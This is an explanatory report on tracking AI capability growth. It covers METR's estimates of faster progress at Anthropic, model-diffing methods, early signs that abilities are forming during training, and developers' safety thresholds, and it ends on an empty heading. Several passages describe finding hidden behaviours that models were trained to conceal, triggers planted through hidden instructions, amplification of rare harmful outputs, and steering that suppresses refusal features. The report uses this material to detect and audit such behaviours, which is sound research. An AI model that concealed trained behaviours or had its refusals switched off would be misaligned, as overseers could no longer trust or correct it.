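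Suppose scores had been rising by one point a month. If they jumped 5 points once and then rose at the old pace, every later version would score about 5 points above the old trend. If the pace instead doubled to two points a month, a version would score 5 points above the old trend after five months and 10 points above it after ten. A tester who has only one version from after the change, released five months later, can't tell whether scores jumped once or began rising faster.

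thezvi concedes that the models Anthropic had released, taken alone, arguably show a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. The scores of the unreleased models make that much harder to believe, because they show the gains continuing at the faster rate. They also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.9 times in METR's assessment. That increase is well within the uncertainty of either figure, so it isn't evidence that the pace was still rising.

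The Indian Express lists three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended between July and October 2026. An analyst who adds such models to a series has to date all the models the same way. Companies usually release a model some time after training it. If she dates the old models by release and the new ones by the end of training, the new ones will appear too early and the line will look too steep. For example, if a 20-point gain took 15 months but appears to have taken 12, the pace will look a quarter faster than it was.

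Unreleased models are also a selected group. A company may abandon a training run that goes badly, and outsiders wouldn't know that a disappointing model was missing from the series. METR's access reduces this risk, but readers can't check by how much.

### What caused the faster pace

Measuring a rate and explaining it require different evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that treats them separately. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI caused the increase. (METR also considers an earlier warning threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).)

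METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports METR's estimate, which is very uncertain, that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

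Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model gave much higher figures in informal polls. On average, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company would speed up less than its employees did. If half of a research project consists of waiting for experiments to run, making the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

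After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist gave a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, and this may simply be the same change happening later at another company. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, because in 2024 they weren't good enough to help much.

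Under this explanation, METR's rate is correct and only the cause is in dispute. In its favour, Epoch's public index has risen along roughly the same line since September 2024. If AI assistance were speeding up research across the industry, one might expect a second bend in that line by now. But public scores leave out the unreleased models that made the difference in Anthropic's case, and Anthropic may use AI more effectively than its competitors.

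A new training method that arrived late should raise the slope once and leave it there, while AI that helps to build better AI should make the slope keep rising. One year of scores is too short to show which is happening, but more data could help. Evidence from inside Anthropic, such as which advances depended on AI, could also help, but that is close to what the company removed. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much, and he promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

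## Finding changes that no test was written for

An index or a time horizon can show that models are improving faster, but neither shows what a new version has learned to do. Benchmarks can show this only for abilities that somebody thought to test. Suppose a developer tests each version on mathematics, programming and chemistry. If a new version became much better at working out where a photograph was taken, none of the scores would change, and the developer might first hear about it from a customer.

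A total score can also hide changes in the abilities it does measure when gains and losses cancel out. Researchers have therefore developed methods, called model diffing, that search for differences between two models without a list of what to look for. A more modest approach is to search the results of existing tests for patterns that the total score hides.

### Splitting up a total score

*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that sorts a benchmark's questions into groups on which models behave differently. A language model reads the questions and reference answers, but not the answers of the models under test. It proposes ten rules for dividing the questions into two to five groups, for example by topic or by the number of reasoning steps, and assigns every question to a group under each rule. The method keeps the rule with the highest score, then repeats the process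 inside each group, producing a tree of increasingly specific abilities.

A rule scores well if each model's results are more consistent within the groups than overall, and if the models differ more from each other within the groups. Suppose the old and new versions each solve half of 200 questions. The variance of each version's results is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One rule separates the questions into arithmetic and finding names in a text. The old version solves 90% of the arithmetic questions and 10% of the name questions, and the new version does the reverse. Within each group, the variance falls to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. The average squared distance between each version's score and their shared mean rises from 0 to 0.16, a gain of the same size. The method averages the two gains and lowers the result if one of the groups is very small. A rule that left both versions at 50% in every group would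 score zero.

On the reading test DROP, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.7 points overall. The tree showed that GPT-5.4 was better at finding people and places in a passage (by 12.5 points for places) but worse at basic arithmetic, counting touchdowns and adding up one sports team's figures. The largest change was a 41.2-point drop on calculations with large numbers.

That drop would be alarming if it came from a large group of questions. The method's settings require at least 100 questions per group, but the paper doesn't report the final group sizes, and some of its percentages seem to come from much smaller groups. On contract law questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%, which match 7 and 8 correct answers out of 9. On anatomy, GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 81.0%, which match 13 and 17 out of 21. Larger groups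 could produce the same percentages (84 and 96 out of 108, for instance), but they would be unlikely to match such small fractions repeatedly.

The 41.2-point drop matches 7 questions out of 17. If GPT-5.4 lost seven questions and gained none, McNemar's exact test would give a *p*-value of about 0.016, before any correction for the number of groups. In a group of 100 questions, chance could not plausibly explain the same drop.

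Some evidence suggests that the groups are meaningful. The researchers built each tree from 1,500 questions and checked it on another 1,500. Each model's weak groups ranked similarly in both halves, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 1.00. But this check covered single models' weaknesses, not the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To confirm the drop, a tester would need to write about a hundred new questions involving large numbers and give them to both versions. Sorting also can't reveal an ability that none of the benchmark's questions require.

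### Comparing answers to ordinary prompts

A tester can look for changes that benchmarks miss by giving both versions the same everyday prompts and comparing their answers. The statistical tests that catch unannounced changes do this too, but they show only that the outputs changed. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) describe a method that puts the changes into words. They took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and had a language model list the differences between the two versions' answers to each. Software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables".

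A language model that reads hundreds of answers will find some patterns that are only coincidences, so the next step is to test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge, again a language model, reads each pair of answers and decides whether the described behaviour is stronger in one model, stronger in the other, or absent. Kempf and colleagues calculate two figures from these verdicts:

- frequency, the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears
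- accuracy, the share of those prompts on which it appears in the model that the hypothesis named

Frequency and accuracy are both necessary because a combined score could make a rare but reliable difference look the same as one that appears everywhere but barely predicts which model wrote the answer. In one experiment, researchers compared a Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the copy gave harmful advice had a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts, but an accuracy of 100%. A judge guessing at random would be right all 17 times only about once in 131,000 tries.

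Three language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was. A hypothesis can be too vague to be useful, such as "gives better answers", or too narrow, such as "uses the character | more often". The last measure was the acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the same prompts used to generate them.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) follows a similar plan and keeps all the answers to one prompt in the same half of the data, so that a quirk of one prompt can't both suggest a hypothesis and confirm it. A tester who checks many hypotheses also has to correct for the number checked.

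Kempf and colleagues compared their method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a language model's internal signals into features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can recognise. In this second method, a separate model reads both versions' answers, and the tester looks for which of that model's features are active more often on one version's answers than on the other's. Because the features come from the separate model, the method works even when the versions' own weights are secret.

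The two methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses were about equally frequent and interesting. The simpler method usually gave more abstract descriptions. For example, it described one version as using tables to organise information, while the sparse autoencoder described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens.

That example comes from a comparison of two real versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025. Both methods found differences that Google had not documented. The stable version wrote in a more conversational style, while the preview used more headings, tables and mathematical notation. Kempf and colleagues checked this by counting tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations, which appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%. These are real changes in behaviour,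 but they don't show that the preview is better at mathematics, and the stable version could presumably draw a table if asked.

The method depends on prompts that bring out the difference. Kempf and colleagues also tried a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, but both showed that the model gave shorter and less detailed answers, a side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues then found that few of their prompts gave the model any reason to reveal the assumption, and that it rarely did so even on those.

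*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two models predict text, which is closer to ability than style is. The method finds kinds of words in context that one model predicts better than the other, such as "were" in "if you were". Differences this specific are hard to connect with anything a user would call an ability.

### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts will usually miss rare differences. Google DeepMind built an agent that writes its own prompts for two models, studies the answers and decides what to try next. It has ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. Its instructions are to assume at first that the models are identical, to look for counterexamples to its own hypotheses, and to report no difference if the evidence is weak.

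Google DeepMind ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models. When asked for a fast way to calculate Fibonacci numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used one well-known algorithm and Gemini 3 Pro another. Gemini 3 Flash often named the hero of a short story Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose more varied names. Another finding looks more like a difference in ability. When a prompt asked for exactly 37 words or 41 characters, Gemini 3 Flash got the length right every time and still wrote natural sentences, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed. Google DeepMind confirmed its findings only with spot checks.

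The agent also found a case that could be mistaken for a difference in programming ability. Gemini 3 Flash noticed a missing indentation in a short piece of Python code, while Gemini 2.5 Flash said there was no error. According to the agent's report, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the line break as a space, as a common text format does, which turned the code into a valid single line. A benchmark would have marked its answer wrong without showing the cause.

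To check the agent, the team gave it two copies of the same model, and it rarely reported a difference. They then gave one copy a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, such as replying in French if the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent often discovered the changed behaviour but was worse at working out what triggered it. In the French case it came close, putting the limit at about 175 characters. When the hidden instruction was to use British spelling if the prompt contained a spelling mistake, one run missed it and instead reported a difference in how the two copies answered "Are you Gemini?". None of the 50 starting prompts contained a spelling mistake, so the agent would have had to think of writing a prompt with one.

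The team also tested the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. The agent found several differences that seemed true on inspection, including shorter answers and less visible working, but it missed the assumption too. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model's training, which had changed so much else. That is a fair explanation, but ordinary training also changes many things at once. If a new version of a commercial model has many obvious differences from the old one, an agent with ten turns may not find the important one.

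Comparing two models still has an advantage over studying one. On subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, the agent almost always did better than a similar agent that had access only to the altered model.

### Amplifying the difference

If a new version does something only once in 10,000 answers, neither a fixed set of prompts nor an agent is likely to see it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to make such behaviour more common during a search. Before choosing a token, a model gives each possible token a score called a logit, which it then converts to a probability. At every step, the method calculates the logits of both versions and combines them:

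*amplified* = *after* + *α*(*after* − *before*)

Here *before* and *after* are a token's logits in the old and new versions, and *α* is a positive number that sets how much to exaggerate the difference. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the new version's probability for each token by (new probability / old probability)^*α*, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, if training raised a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, setting *α* to 1 multiplies it by ten again, to about 1%. Because this happens at every token, even a small *α* can have a large effect over a whole answer.

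Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. When amplified with *α* at 0.3, it did so about once in 30. In another experiment, after 5% of its reinforcement learning, a small model still refused a request in all 50,000 attempts. The amplified version complied about once in 25 attempts, revealing a change that ordinary sampling showed only much later in training.

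The method is meant to find rare behaviours, and Goodfire warns that it can't measure how common they are. It also requires the logits of both versions, which outsiders can seldom get, and the answers become incoherent if *α* is too large. When testing for capabilities, a further problem is that amplified answers come from a mixture of the two versions. If the mixture solved a hard problem, the tester would still have to find out whether the new version could solve it alone.

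*Diff Mining* (2026) also uses differences in logits, but searches them for signs of what a model was fine-tuned on, even when the text is unrelated. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two further methods on 56 models trained to have particular behaviours and not to admit them. One method amplifies differences in logits, and the other isolates the main direction in which training moved the weights. The second worked well on models that had learned the behaviour from documents written for the purpose, but was hardly better than the baseline on those that had learned it from example conversations. A search may therefore find nothing only because the tester used the wrong method for that kind of training.

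### Looking inside both models

A tester who has both sets of weights can compare what happens inside the models. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same text and learns one list of features for the pair. Each feature *i* has a strength *f*ᵢ, which depends on the text and is usually zero, and two directions, *a*ᵢ in model A and *b*ᵢ in model B. Training adjusts them until the features rebuild both sets of activations as closely as possible:

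activations of A ≈ *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ + …

activations of B ≈ *f*₁*b*₁ + *f*₂*b*₂ + …

If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are about equally long, both models use the feature. If *b*ᵢ is almost zero, the feature seems to belong to model A alone. Researchers measure this by dividing the length of *a*ᵢ by the sum of the two lengths, so 0.5 means the feature is shared and 1 means it is exclusive to A.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to overlook exclusive features, because a shared feature helps to rebuild both models' activations. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve part of the list for each model. For a feature reserved for A, they fix *b*ᵢ at zero, so nothing pushes the feature to become shared. Their tool can also compare models with different architectures, which helps when a new version is built differently from the old one.

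They used the tool to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They found a feature exclusive to Qwen that is associated with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one exclusive to Llama that is associated with American exceptionalism. To test whether a feature affects behaviour, they steered the model by adding some of the feature's direction to its activations or subtracting it. When they suppressed Qwen's feature, the model answered a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. When they strengthened it, the model produced propaganda. This is good evidence that the feature influences the model's answers, which activity on political texts alone would not show.

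In a second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken unexpectedly found a feature exclusive to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled its refusal to reproduce copyrighted text. When they suppressed the feature, the model tried to recite song lyrics but mostly made them up.

The tool has serious limits. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that one comparison can produce thousands of features, few of which may correspond to meaningful risks, and that the researchers had not yet applied the tool to frontier models. In tests on artificial data with known answers, the reserved lists recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false alarms. Results also vary with the random choices made in training the crosscoder. Across five training runs, the feature for the Communist Party's positions appeared in all five and the one for American exceptionalism in four, while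 more specific features about China appeared in only two or three.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also had trouble in early experiments that compared a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. This is a problem because many new versions are the old model with further training. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that current methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to small amounts of fine-tuning. The adapted method found no spurious differences between two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which is reassuring, but identical copies have no rotated features to test it on.

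Even a truly exclusive feature is only one way of representing something. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may contain accurate information about the Communist Party's positions without having a single direction for them. Similarly, an old version might have the same ability as the new one but represent it differently.

### From a difference to an ability

Most of these findings concern style or disposition, such as tables, story names, refusals and political slant. One reason is the choice of prompts. Google DeepMind's starting prompts include questions about the capital of Australia and the equation 3*x* + 7 = 22, which both versions would get right. An agent can move on to harder questions, but it also has to identify the better answer. A language model can easily detect that only one answer has a table, but if two versions give different proofs of a difficult theorem, it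 may not detect that only one is valid.

Some researchers have tried to connect internal differences with abilities. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) sorted the features that distinguish a Gemma model from a further-trained copy, and reported increases of 151.7% for instruction following and 43.8% for multilingual abilities. These percentages describe features found by a crosscoder, not how well the copy performs.

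In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing an ability. They compared the small model Qwen2.5 3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. On 100 prompts, the trained version named a correct tool 19% of the time and the original never did. They raised the trained version's success rate by up to 65 percentage points by strengthening one feature exclusive to that version.

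The feature mostly responds to the template in which the model writes a tool call, rather than to tool use in general, so it may not reflect a new capability. When the researchers passed the original model's activations through the crosscoders, without training the model, it named a correct tool in 6.8% of cases on average, though still never in the right format. They say that they measured the tendency to make correct calls, and they don't claim the original wholly lacked the ability. They didn't search for a prompt that would bring it out. The 65-point gain is also the best result from many settings, measured on only 40 prompts, and they haven't repeated it on new ones.

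A difference found by diffing is therefore a hypothesis about capability, and testing it requires a task with a right answer. Gemini's exact word counts would be a good place to start. A tester could write 200 new prompts that each ask for a specific number of words, then count the words in the responses with a script. If Gemini 2.5 Flash still did much worse than Gemini 3 Flash, the tester could let it number the words as it drafts and give it several attempts. If it then matched Gemini 3 Flash, the newer model would have gained only the ability to hit the word count without these aids.

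A tester can also have a language model invent tasks, which Lu, Hu and Clune proposed in 2025 as a way to discover what a model can do. She could give the same tasks to both versions and look for those that only the new one solves. This method searches for abilities directly instead of starting from differences in style, and it can cover subjects that no benchmark includes.

With so many tasks, some will seem to show a new ability by chance, so the evaluator has to retest any promising result on fresh tasks of the same kind. She also has to check the answer keys, because the model that writes the tasks can get the answers wrong. This is most likely on the hardest tasks, where a new ability might appear. Tasks whose solutions a program can verify, such as code that must pass tests or a puzzle with fixed rules, avoid much of this problem, but they limit the search to abilities that a program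 can check.

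## Signs inside a training run that an ability is forming

Developers can also use checkpoints saved during training to see what changed inside the model before an ability appeared. If the same change always comes shortly before a particular ability, they can watch for it in the next training run, which may warn them before the ability appears. If the ability is dangerous, the warning could give them time to pause the run or tighten security.

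### Copying from earlier in the text

Most of what researchers know about the signs that an ability is forming comes from one simple ability, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Language models do this with attention heads, small components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again, a type of attention head called an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and makes the token that followed it, "Lovelace", more likely. This also works on random sequences that were not in the model's training data, because the head applies a rule instead of recalling a phrase.

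An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next one. In "Ada Lovelace", for example, "Lovelace" then carries information about "Ada" that the induction head can search for. A standard model with only one layer can't combine these two steps, so it never forms induction heads.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They also became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" has already followed "Mrs" twice.

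When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do both steps, one-layer models improved in the same way. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the improvement. For large models, the evidence was only a correlation, sometimes based on 15 checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues later copied attention patterns into an earlier Pythia checkpoint and found both kinds of head among them. Their repetition task needed both kinds.

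### Progress behind a flat score

In 2022 researchers described a stranger kind of delay, called grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets them right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed the inner workings of a small network that did this with addition modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of all possible sums and soon got those right, but did badly on the rest for about 10,000 passes through the data.

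The finished network treated numbers as angles. To add *a* and *b*, it gave each possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* is a whole number. This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. The network used five values of *k*, and adding up the five waves made the correct answer stand out from its neighbours.

Nanda and colleagues then calculated two versions of the loss at the earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss uses only the five waves, and excluded loss uses everything except them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network just memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary loss on new sums stayed flat, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, because the network was gradually coming to depend on the waves. Its loss on new sums dropped suddenly only after that, as training removed the memorised answers.

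Quantities like these, which researchers call progress measures, show that an abrupt gain in a score can follow a long, gradual change inside the model. But Nanda and colleagues knew which waves to measure only because they had already studied the finished network, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive progress measures this way. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the sudden gain would come.

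### A forecast with a date

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to use the previous-token head to predict when an ability would emerge. The paper is a single-author preprint about very small models and an ability whose mechanism was already known, but Howe tests the predictions unusually strictly.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The models learned to copy repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400, where a step is one update of the weights. A rule raised an alarm when a previous-token head in the first layer passed a fixed strength. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier alarms nearly always learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly).

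*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula that estimates when induction heads will form, based on settings such as the batch size and the length of the texts. The formula would give the same estimate for all 30 models.

Training loss ranked the runs just as well, with the same correlation of 0.977. But the best rule based on loss gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so in practice it detected the ability as it arrived. Howe therefore argues that researchers should always report the warning time alongside the correlation. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports both warning times and false alarms, though for a monitor of harmful behaviour rather than ability. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.0%, but its median warning was zero steps. Among 24 runs, the alarm came early in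 four, on time in 16 and late in four.

Howe checked for false alarms in 15 training runs where the model would never learn to copy. Ten models trained on text without repetition, so they had no reason to learn copying, and the other five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs. Few other studies of early warnings include such runs, and without them a researcher can't tell a real precursor from something that happens in every training run.

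Howe then held the rule fixed, predicting that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on newly trained models. The prediction was right for all ten wider models that saw less repetition, and for nine of ten models that learned a different artificial language. Six more blocked runs produced no false alarms. Howe published the predictions before starting these runs, but in the project's own repository rather than an independent registry.

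The forecasts are good, but the task was fairly easy. Guessing step 6,525 for each of the original 30 models would have been off by at most 875 steps. The false-alarm rate is also less certain than Howe implies with the word "certified". The best version of the rule raised no alarms in 33 blocked runs across the whole project, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

### When the precursor has another use

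Howe also designed a new artificial language to make the rule fail. In it, knowing the token before the current one helped to predict the next token even when nothing repeated, so previous-token heads were useful whether or not a model could learn to copy. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs.

A stricter rule raised an alarm only if the previous-token head was strong and the same check also showed a slight improvement in copying. It gave no false alarms in those ten runs. On ten models that could learn to copy, it ranked the dates perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe chose the rule before seeing the results, but it has been tested only once in a language designed to cause false alarms. A different language might produce both signs without the ability to copy.

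The 975-step delay between the alarm and the ability also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had almost the same effect. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a roughly constant proportion of the way to the ability, about 84%, so multiplying the alarm's step number by 1.19 gives an estimate of when the ability will appear. Howe tested this on five new runs, predicting that the ability would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm's step number, and all five fell within that range.

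The new rule works across more changes to the training recipe, but its predictions are much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 would mean that the ability should form between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That 1,375-step window is nearly as wide as the full range of steps at which the ability formed in the original 30 models. A developer who changed the learning rate would still be warned that the ability was coming, but would have little basis for predicting which run would develop it first.

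Howe found the same order of events in published checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of another open family, OLMo. In OLMo 2, the previous-token head had formed by 1 billion tokens, and the ability was first visible at 21 billion. The ability could have appeared at any point in between, so the public checkpoints don't show how much warning a developer would have had. The induction heads in one small Pythia model also lost much of their strength late in training, so a developer can't assume an ability will last once it has formed.

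### Following features through training

An alarm like Howe's tracks one component that the researcher chose in advance. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked more broadly by training a crosscoder on several checkpoints of the same run instead of on two finished models. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after a plural noun. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters went from near chance to more than 90% accuracy between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

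At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much removing each feature would change the model's preference for the correct word. They ignored the direction of the change and divided its size by the feature's total across the checkpoints. The table shows these shares for three features.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
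| The word ending "-ists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The model seems to have relied first on pieces of words and later on broader grammatical categories. A benchmark couldn't have shown this, because it measures only whether the verb was right. The method is better at explaining a gain than predicting one. Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints after looking for jumps in accuracy and changes inside the model, and they inferred each feature's meaning from the texts that activated it most.

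Accuracy was stable after 4 billion tokens, but the important features kept changing, so here too a new feature doesn't necessarily mean a new ability.

### Forecasting from weaker models

A developer may want a warning before it starts the expensive training run at all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get one from weaker models that still score at chance. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a small model on different numbers of examples of a task. The more examples they used, the weaker the checkpoint at which the score began to rise. They described this with the curve

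*E* = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *D* is the number of examples, *E* is the pretraining loss at which the score starts to rise, and the other letters stand for constants fitted to the data. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

The researchers used checkpoints with 3 billion parameters to predict the loss at which models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed. The predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. The researchers then removed the strongest of the small checkpoints to see how early a forecast could work. Forecasts for MMLU and GSM8K worked using models with about a quarter of the computing power needed for the ability. Forecasts for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and CoLA, a test of grammar, required models with about half.

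An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve problems from the programming benchmark APPS at a loss 0.15 below that of its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because no Llama 2 model that large existed.

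Snell and colleagues say the fine-tuning might speed up a change that was coming anyway, or might bring out an ability the weaker model already had. If the ability was already there, the method predicts when it will become visible in ordinary tests, and the stronger model's success would be less novel than it looked.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, treat fine-tuning as one of several ways to make a test easier, and use hints instead. They might show a model the first part of a worked solution, for example, or hide some of its words. Even a weak model then solves some problems, so there is a trend to extend. In its simplest form, their formula for the score is

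σ(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃)

where *C* is the logarithm (base 10) of the training compute, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is the same function as in Epoch's index. If *β*₁ were 1 and *β*₂ were 4, showing half the solution (*H* = 0.5) would raise the total in brackets by 2, as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. A small model's score with help would then indicate the score of a much larger model without it.

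Researchers predicted one model's 25.9% score on GSM8K to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. To make this forecast, they had a stronger model, with the solution in its prompt, influence the smaller models' choice of each token. Extrapolating from the ordinary scores gave a figure 13 points too low. Chance differences between training runs greatly affected accuracy, with an average error of 3.3 points when most model sizes had several seeds and 10.2 points with the original seeds alone.

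This range is far longer than Snell and colleagues achieved, though the two studies used different models. But the researchers already had the scores they were predicting. Their main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero, which would show whether hints can predict an ability that doesn't arrive.

For coding agents, *Before They Can Solve* (2026) uses records of successful agents to judge which base models are worth expensive further training. Its rankings closely matched the later SWE-bench Verified scores of ten public models. A ranking helps a developer choose between models but doesn't show when any of them will reach a given level.

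### What a developer would need

To use an alarm like Howe's, a developer has to name the ability in advance, know what forms inside the model before it, and save checkpoints often enough to see which forms first. Howe points out that nobody knows a precursor for most of the abilities that worry developers, such as designing a cyberattack. Forecasts based on fine-tuning or hints don't require knowing the mechanism, but they require a test of the ability and training examples or worked solutions. None of these methods would find an ability nobody had thought of.

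Frontier developers have worked on parts of the problem. Olsson and colleagues did their research at Anthropic. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI has predicted some scores from models with a thousandth of the compute, but only for abilities that the smaller models already showed. In neither case was a company watching a commercial training run for an ability that had not yet appeared.

False alarms would be especially hard to measure at that scale, because a company usually trains a large model only once. Howe suggests building a library of blocked runs by removing the training data that an ability depends on. For copying, this meant removing repeated text. For cyberattacks, a developer could leave security material out of a small model's training, but the model might still learn much of the skill from ordinary programming, in which case the run would not be blocked.

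## Deciding that a new version has crossed a line

If a new version might be able to break into well-defended computer systems, its developer must decide whether to release it, restrict it or hold it back, often before testing is finished and usually while some of the evidence is still unclear. The large developers therefore publish policies that set out in advance which abilities would make them change their plans.

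A policy for deciding whether a new version has crossed a line needs a threshold, which describes an ability and what the developer will do once a model has it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards even while developing the model. The policy also needs triggers for retesting, a margin for abilities the tests may have missed, and a rule for unclear results.

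### Leaving a margin

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs much stronger security if it can complete half of a set of simulated attacks. The developer would need to act at a measured score well below 50%. In the past, outside experts have raised the developer's own scores by 15 points with better prompts and longer runs. The score has a standard error of 4 points, so the true figure could be 7 points higher. Scores have also been rising by 2 points a month, which would add 6 points before the next test in three months. Subtracting 15, 7 and 6 from 50 gives an alert line of 22%.

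Adding the allowances together is cautious, because the developer is unlikely to need all of them at once. But the 15 points are only a guess based on earlier models, and a new version may have abilities that are harder to bring out.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses alert thresholds of this kind, which should flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies that sign it to leave a margin for under-elicitation and later improvements. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If such a rule doesn't include a number, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has followed it.

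### The cost of each mistake

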